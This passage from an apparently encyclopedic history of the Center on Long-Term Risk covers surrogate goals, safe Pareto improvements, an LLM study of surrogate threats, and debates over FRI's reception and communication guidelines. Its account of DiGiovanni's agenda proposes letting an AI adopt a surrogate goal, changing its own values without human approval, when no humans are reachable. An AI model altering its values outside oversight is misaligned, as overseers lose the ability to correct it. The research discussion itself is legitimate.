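- The surrogate goal must not get in the way of Alice's other goals. She could choose something very rare, or care about it only when somebody makes a threat, but then she needs a reliable way to tell threats from ordinary offers to trade.
- Bob must not be able to threaten both goals with one act. Preventing murder would be a bad surrogate goal, because a death threat would still work. Alice might also prefer a goal without an upper limit, so that Bob can raise the stakes with a bigger sphere instead of adding a death threat.
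- Bob must believe that Alice really cares about the sphere.
- The change should make threatening Alice neither more nor less attractive. If it makes threats less profitable, Bob may punish her for adopting it, and he would aim the punishment at her original goal. If it makes them more profitable, she will face more of them.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who considered a similar idea independently, objected that it would not be stable, because once Alice truly cares about platinum spheres, she has a reason to protect them with another surrogate goal or to stop caring about them. Baumann replied that Alice could commit to making no further changes. An agent that chose the best overall policy in advance would not need to change its goals at all, because it could follow the policy of taking threats against the sphere seriously.

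When many agents adopt surrogate goals, the problem gets harder. If Alice's relatives also want her to live, a death threat puts pressure on all of them, but a threat to make the sphere affects only Alice. Bob may then prefer the death threat. The whole family could adopt the same surrogate goal, but they would have to coordinate on it, and some of them might do better by choosing a different one.

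Baumann's *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals* singled out two obstacles, one of which is private information. Suppose Alice thinks Bob would lose 5 by carrying out either threat, but Bob knows he would lose 8 by carrying out the one involving the sphere. He will keep threatening to kill her. Alice could choose a surrogate goal for which Bob would lose much less by carrying out his threat, but this would weaken her bargaining position. With perfect information, a tiny concession would be enough. Baumann's 2019 follow-up, *Surrogate goals and private information*, developed a mathematical model of the case in which only the threatener knows these losses.

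The other obstacle is that a surrogate goal is harder to make credible if it doesn't interfere with the original goals. People learn what someone values partly from what they do. Alice avoids danger every day, so Bob has good evidence that she wants to live. If her surrogate goal works as intended, she devotes no resources to it, so Bob has little reason to believe she has it. She could devote some resources to preventing platinum spheres to convince him, but that would be a waste by her original standards. Baumann hoped that developers could make an AI's goals transparent enough to avoid this problem.

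### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld later developed the idea into a mathematical theory with Vincent Conitzer, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Their paper, *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, describes two countries that both want a desert with large oil reserves. Each country appoints a representative to decide whether to demand the desert or yield. If both send armies to demand it, the countries fight a devastating war.

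The countries could instead agree that neither will raise an army, and each could tell its representative to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. The representatives then face the same choice as before, so they should make the same demands. A representative who would have yielded still yields, but if both would have demanded the desert, the result is now a harmless dispute.

This is a *safe Pareto improvement* (SPI). Let G be the original game and S the new one. Let Π(G) be the outcome when the representatives play G, and u the payoffs to the countries. S is an SPI on G if

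u(Π(S)) ≥ u(Π(G))

for every country with certainty. The countries don't need to know what Π(G) will be. Tomasik's compromise, by contrast, depends on the sides' beliefs about who would win. If the ecologists and the welfarists each think they have a 70% chance, both will turn down a deal worth 60.

The certainty comes from assuming that representatives never choose an option when another is better whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. The second assumption seems reasonable for the representatives, whose incentives haven't changed, but less so for the countries. Once a country knows a clash will be harmless, it may want to appoint a more aggressive representative, and the other country may then refuse to take part.

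Anthony DiGiovanni, a researcher at CLR, and his colleagues extended the theory in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024). They studied programs that renegotiate when their original strategies would lead to a bad outcome. For example, one AI may insist on a 50% say in a successor's values, while another demands 80% and threatens to set off a doomsday device. Both can keep these demands but agree that if talks fail, they will compete for control without the device. The researchers also found conditions under which each agent would choose such an arrangement for itself, which the definition of an SPI does not guarantee.

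Players may also disagree about which SPI to use. *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) showed that this problem can grow as SPIs become more widely available. One of its examples is a version of the game of Chicken in which two players each choose to dare or swerve, and each gets −9 if both dare. With suitable commitments and side payments, the players can replace every payoff v by 0.5v + 2.5. Each player then gets −2 if both dare, and the highest payoff stays at 5. Since the new payoffs keep the same order and relative spacing, the players have no reason to behave differently.

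Sauerberg and Oesterheld then generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size, from three to nine options per player. Allowing payments made SPIs much more common and their benefits larger. But payments also tended to make agreeing on one SPI harder, because they could shift the gains from one player to the other.

In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tested whether language models can treat a surrogate threat like a real one. They wrote 101 scenarios. In a typical one, a rival threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking a business unless its owner leaves the local market. In the surrogate version, the rival threatens to burn the $100 instead. The owner's AI agent should be equally likely to give in to either threat.

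Simply explaining surrogate goals in a prompt worked poorly. Fine-tuning, which trains a model further on examples of the desired responses, worked much better. So did a three-step method in which a model detects a surrogate threat, translates it into an ordinary one, and responds to the translation in a fresh context that does not mention surrogate goals. The fresh context matters because a model might be less likely to give in if the prompt shows that the threat is harmless.

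The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' responses by roughly 1 to 5%, compared with about 9% for fine-tuning. Oesterheld and colleagues tested older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, and gave them only two choices, to give in or not. The results suggest that developers can get an AI to act as if it had a surrogate goal. They don't show whether a real threatener would believe the AI had that goal and change targets, which is the harder part of Baumann's proposal.

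CLR published DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* in April 2026. DiGiovanni expects advanced AIs to use SPIs by default but thinks that they or their developers might rule SPIs out by mistake. For instance, a developer might forbid an AI to change its values without human approval. If a war between AIs then killed all humans, the surviving AI could never get approval to adopt a surrogate goal. DiGiovanni suggests a narrow exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any humans.

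Under the agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) plans to test whether current models make commitments that would rule out SPIs, to study when agents would want to use SPIs, and to prepare for AI systems to do more of the research. The work on when agents would want to use SPIs includes whether SPIs encourage agents to demand more. One possible safeguard is *participation independence*, which requires an agent to make the same demands as it would if the other side had refused to take part. Another requires the agent to make the demands it would have made if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse. Researchers don't yet agree on whether this second condition, which appears stricter, is necessary. CLR says that SPIs are one of two agendas that cover most of its current work.

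## How far the work reached and how it was received

Most of the evidence of FRI's reach concerns what a small number of specialists thought of its work. In late 2018, a reader of the Effective Altruism Forum asked the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) for evidence that its research was useful to others in the field. EAF replied, in the comments on its 2018 review, that LessWrong readers had responded well to Max Daniel's talk on s-risks, that the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford had quoted several FRI publications in its research agenda, and that researchers at other organisations had usually given positive feedback in person. EAF gave no figures for website visits or citations, and neither that review nor the next year's contains any. The nearest thing to a readership figure is that EAF sent its first research newsletter to about 70 researchers in 2019.

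Given the date, EAF presumably meant the Global Priorities Institute's *Research Agenda* (2017), which sets out questions for academics who want to work on how to do the most good. A citation there shows that the people who chose those questions knew FRI's work, but not that it changed their minds. *A Research Agenda for the Global Priorities Institute* (Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues, 2019) has a section on whether humanity's continued existence has positive or negative value. FRI's researchers had written about this question for years, as had other people.

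Co-authorship is stronger evidence of the work's reach. In 2019 the philosopher William MacAskill, a co-author of that agenda, released "The Evidentialist's Wager" with a group that included FRI researchers. It argues that someone unsure which decision theory is right should lean towards evidential decision theory, because in a very large universe much more is at stake if that theory is correct. Similar reasoning about distant agents had been central to Oesterheld's work at FRI.

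### The talk on LessWrong

Daniel's talk *S-risks* (2017) was for people who had never heard of the idea, and it received more than a hundred comments on LessWrong. One long-standing member called it clearly the most important thing they had read there in a long time, and asked why everyone shouldn't work on s-risks from then on.

David Althaus asked this reader whether they had missed the 2016 essay that introduced the term, or whether it had failed to explain the term. The reader had seen similar articles before, but this was the first that had shaken them. Gloor replied that he and Althaus had deliberately kept the essay balanced, setting out different perspectives without making strong claims, and that he was concerned it had not got the point across.

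Other readers were less impressed. One had to scroll so far to find out what an s-risk was that they lost interest, and Daniel then added a definition at the top. Another objected to a line comparing the severity of s-risks to that of factory farming, because it relied on the audience already agreeing about animals. A third thought people on LessWrong had known about such risks all along. FRI's Kaj Sotala disagreed, saying he couldn't recall anyone there treating them as a separate category that needed its own research.

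The most substantial criticism came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher. He guessed that s-risks were about 100 times less likely than existential risks, and that the available ways of reducing them were perhaps 10 times less effective. On those numbers, an s-risk would have to be about a thousand times worse than an existential risk for work on the two to be equally valuable. Christiano accepted that someone who thought s-risks were a million times worse should mostly work on them, but he didn't think a careful treatment of moral uncertainty would support such a ratio. The best direct intervention he could think of was making civilisation less vulnerable to extortion, which he thought much less urgent than getting AI to do what people want.

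The talk was well received, as EAF said, and it persuaded some readers to take s-risks seriously. But even Gloor said in the discussion thread that he would put s-risks first only given values on which reducing suffering matters much more than promoting happiness.

### A prize and two reviews

Christiano soon judged FRI's work again, as one of three judges of the AI Alignment Prize, a competition for ideas on how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Its first round ran from 3 November to 31 December 2017 and drew more than 40 entries. Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano (2018), in *Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, named six winners. Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in Berkeley, won the first prize of $5,000. FRI researchers won two of the five $2,000 prizes, Baumann for his post on surrogate goals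 and Oesterheld for work on which decision theories AI systems would end up following.

The judges called adding safeguards to an AI's goals a promising idea and were glad to see it treated in more detail. They described Oesterheld's approach as new. FRI won as many of the six prizes as MIRI, a much larger organisation. Three judges and a few dozen entries make a small sample, but the result suggests that researchers who didn't share FRI's priorities could still find its technical work useful.

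A donor who reviewed AI safety organisations every year reached a similar view. The donor, who wrote under a pseudonym, compared what each group had published with what it spent, to help others decide where to give. The review for 2018 assessed four papers by FRI authors:

- Oesterheld's paper on approval-directed agents interested the reviewer most. People in AI safety discussed decision theory a great deal, yet the reviewer knew of no earlier attempt to check which theory a learning system actually follows.
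- Baumann's post on surrogate goals got a mostly neutral summary and one technical query.
- Sotala and Gloor's paper on superintelligence and suffering covered the possibilities well, but the reviewer thought it focused too much on suffering when the future could go badly in many other ways.
- Another paper by Sotala argued that norms of collaboration in today's AI industry might carry over to more advanced AI. The reviewer could not see how anyone would bring such norms about.

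The reviewer described several papers from other organisations as excellent, but none of these four. The reviewer also called negative utilitarianism absurd and potentially dangerous, and thought EAF had leaned towards it in the past. FRI's research on cooperating with people who hold other values made them somewhat less worried. A year later they still thought suffering-focused ethics was misguided, but granted that FRI had approached it thoughtfully.

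The review for 2019 found no work directly relevant to AI alignment with an FRI researcher as lead author. This was a fair count of what outsiders could read, but it understates what FRI did that year because it did not count internal drafts or workshops.

### What the institute thought it had done badly

EAF acknowledged in its reviews that outsiders found FRI's research hard to use. In its 2018 answer on the forum, it reported critics' view that FRI's presentation was often too long and too broad, and might lead readers to dismiss the ideas as absurd before considering them. EAF was working on this but expected it to be some time before improvements showed.

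In the same review, the Effective Altruism Foundation said it had made a mistake by not putting enough effort into consolidating its internal research and publishing an agenda, when FRI was already more than five years old. An agenda would probably have improved coordination between its own researchers and others. The agenda, "Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence", came out at the end of 2019, with Jesse Clifton as its main author.

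EAF also tried to reach researchers in person. In 2018 it held more than 80 coaching sessions on priorities and careers. It estimated that the resulting career changes were equivalent to at least $400,000 in donations to EAF, a preliminary figure that depends on how it valued its own priorities. In 2019 it advised 13 people who were considering work on s-risks and made six grants worth $221,306. Another $600,000 remained in its fund, partly because it had failed to hire someone to research grants.

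Three workshops in 2019 brought in more outside experts. The first, in Berlin in March, was for junior researchers, and the last, near London in November, included both junior and more experienced people. The May workshop in the San Francisco Bay Area lasted two and a half days and drew 21 AI safety and strategy researchers from organizations including DeepMind, OpenAI, MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. According to the Effective Altruism Foundation, participants rated the content 4.3 out of 5 on average and said attending was about four times as valuable as what they would otherwise have been doing.

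The host collected these ratings from people who had chosen to attend. The guest list is better evidence, since two years earlier few such people had worked with FRI. But EAF did not attract all of them through its research alone, because Nick Beckstead, a philosopher who was then a programme officer at the Open Philanthropy Project, had invited some of them.

### Two groups that rarely worked together

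Until 2018, researchers focused on existential risks and those focused on s-risks collaborated little, although both groups cared about the long-term future and especially about AI. EAF thought its work had received less attention as a result.

Gloor had described one source of the divide in the LessWrong discussion. People who give priority to suffering have a reason to get others to examine their values now, because those values affect whether they should try to prevent s-risks or to secure humanity's survival. People who expect the good in the future to outweigh the bad have a reason to urge caution about such questions and leave them to a wiser civilisation. Gloor acknowledged that the second attitude makes cooperation easier, since everyone can then work on safe AI whatever they eventually conclude about ethics.

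EAF moved some way towards this second attitude. After asking other researchers for feedback, it did less public advocacy for its moral views and more research on how to reduce s-risks, which it considered more pressing anyway. It encouraged others who worked on s-risks to do the same, and its staff visited other research groups.

In 2019, EAF and Beckstead each wrote guidelines on how to discuss the long-term future and circulated them together. In his guidelines, Beckstead asked writers to mention beliefs and priorities that mattered to people working on s-risks, including the possibility that humanity survives but its future is deeply flawed. Several organisations endorsed the guidelines, including MIRI and the careers charity 80,000 Hours, as did MacAskill, Toby Ord and the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

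EAF asked people who were pessimistic about the future to communicate with more nuance, in guidelines written by Jonas Vollmer, Stefan Torges, Gloor and Althaus. The September 2019 version, which Knutsson quotes, covered all public communication, from personal blogs to scholarly publications. It said writers should generally discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks without mentioning that the future could be bad overall. Those who wanted to discuss the more basic questions should go beyond academic norms in presenting the best arguments against their own position. EAF gave safety as its reason, warning that people with a particular set of beliefs, including that the future will probably contain more bad than good, were especially likely to do harm. It did not want to add to their number.

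This was a considerable change for FRI. Only the year before, Althaus had published his formula for working out whether a person should expect the future to be net negative.

### The grant and the objections

The Open Philanthropy Project awarded EAF its $1 million grant in July 2019. Spread evenly over two years, the grant came to $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's planned budget for 2020. Beckstead was one of the two people who investigated the grant. On its page about the grant, Open Philanthropy wrote that it shared the aim of preventing suffering but had felt "ambivalent about EAF's work to date". It thought such speculative, suffering-focused work could be counterproductive unless people communicated about it carefully.

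When EAF described the arrangement in its 2019 review, one commenter on the forum thought the exchange looked uneven. The commenter argued that people who believe happiness can outweigh suffering already have reason to want to avoid astronomical suffering, so they give up little by mentioning s-risks. EAF, in return, was to stress uncertainty about its own moral views and cite arguments against them. The commenter accepted that this might be worthwhile for research on s-risks, but said that anyone who thought it important to promote suffering-focused ethics might see it as a loss. They suggested a separate organisation for each purpose.

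Vollmer replied that the two documents contained fairly similar requests for writers to mention moral uncertainty and the arguments that mattered to the other side while still representing their own views honestly. He said balanced arguments would also be more persuasive to people in effective altruism, and that EAF's recent workshops and drafts had attracted much more engagement than its earlier writing on ethics. He added that most of the feedback on the guidelines had been positive and that EAF would revise or drop them if they did not work.

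After reading both documents, the commenter accepted that the bargain might be fair but noted that EAF's guidelines encouraged authors to include objections to their own moral views, while Beckstead's encouraged authors to discuss the other side's practical concerns. Vollmer had acknowledged that Beckstead's document did not give suffering-focused views as a concrete example. In his reply, Vollmer argued reasonably that EAF gained from the arrangement, but this does not remove the asymmetry.

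Knutsson, who had worked at FRI and was by then a doctoral student in Stockholm, published a much harsher criticism in October 2019. Torges had shown him the guidelines that July, describing them as part of a coordinated effort that would benefit both sides. EAF would promote pessimism about the future less, and in return it had been able to comment on important material by 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book. Knutsson objected and asked FRI to remove him from its website.

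Knutsson argued that the arrangement undermined free inquiry, particularly because neither document was public. He also gave examples of how it worked in practice. One involved his paper arguing that traditional utilitarianism faces its own version of the objection about destroying the world, since it could require killing everyone to replace them with happier beings. After a journal had accepted the paper, Torges asked whether he had considered changing its title or abstract. Knutsson refused, and Torges dropped the matter.

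Knutsson doubted that fear of violence fully explained the guidelines. Several people who had endorsed Beckstead's document had themselves promoted moral theories that can justify killing. He suspected that the funder also wanted to weaken a competing view of ethics. He gathered from a conversation with an EAF manager that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written its guidelines. When he asked both organisations about this, Open Philanthropy had nothing to add to its grant page, and Torges declined to answer.

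The public record supports part of this account. The Effective Altruism Foundation wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and gave the Open Philanthropy grant as an example. Open Philanthropy named careless communication as a reason for its ambivalence. Both connected EAF's communication with whether it deserved support, but neither described the guidelines as a condition of the grant. The claim that the funder wanted to suppress a rival ethical view is Knutsson's inference, and he wrote that he did not mean to ascribe malicious intentions to anyone at EAF or FRI.

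EAF published both sets of guidelines in December 2019. Its review of the year lists the handling of the guidelines among EAF's mistakes, though it does not name Knutsson. EAF had not sought feedback systematically enough, which left some people in its network dissatisfied, and it thought it should have published the full documents sooner.

### A name without "suffering"

Three months later, FRI became the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR). It explained that the old name was confusing and grandiose. "Institute" suggested that the group mainly produced academic publications, but it also made grants, ran workshops and advised people on their careers. The word is also legally protected in the United Kingdom. The Effective Altruism Foundation's name was a problem too, because EAF had handed over its work building the movement in German-speaking countries, and people could easily confuse it with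 the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate British organisation.

The staff and people in their network came up with more than 600 ideas for a new name. They left out the word "suffering" because, in their experience, academics and others outside effective altruism associated it with direct charity or activism on present-day problems. They hoped that "risk" would still convey that the group wanted to prevent bad outcomes, and referred to suffering in the tagline and mission statement instead.
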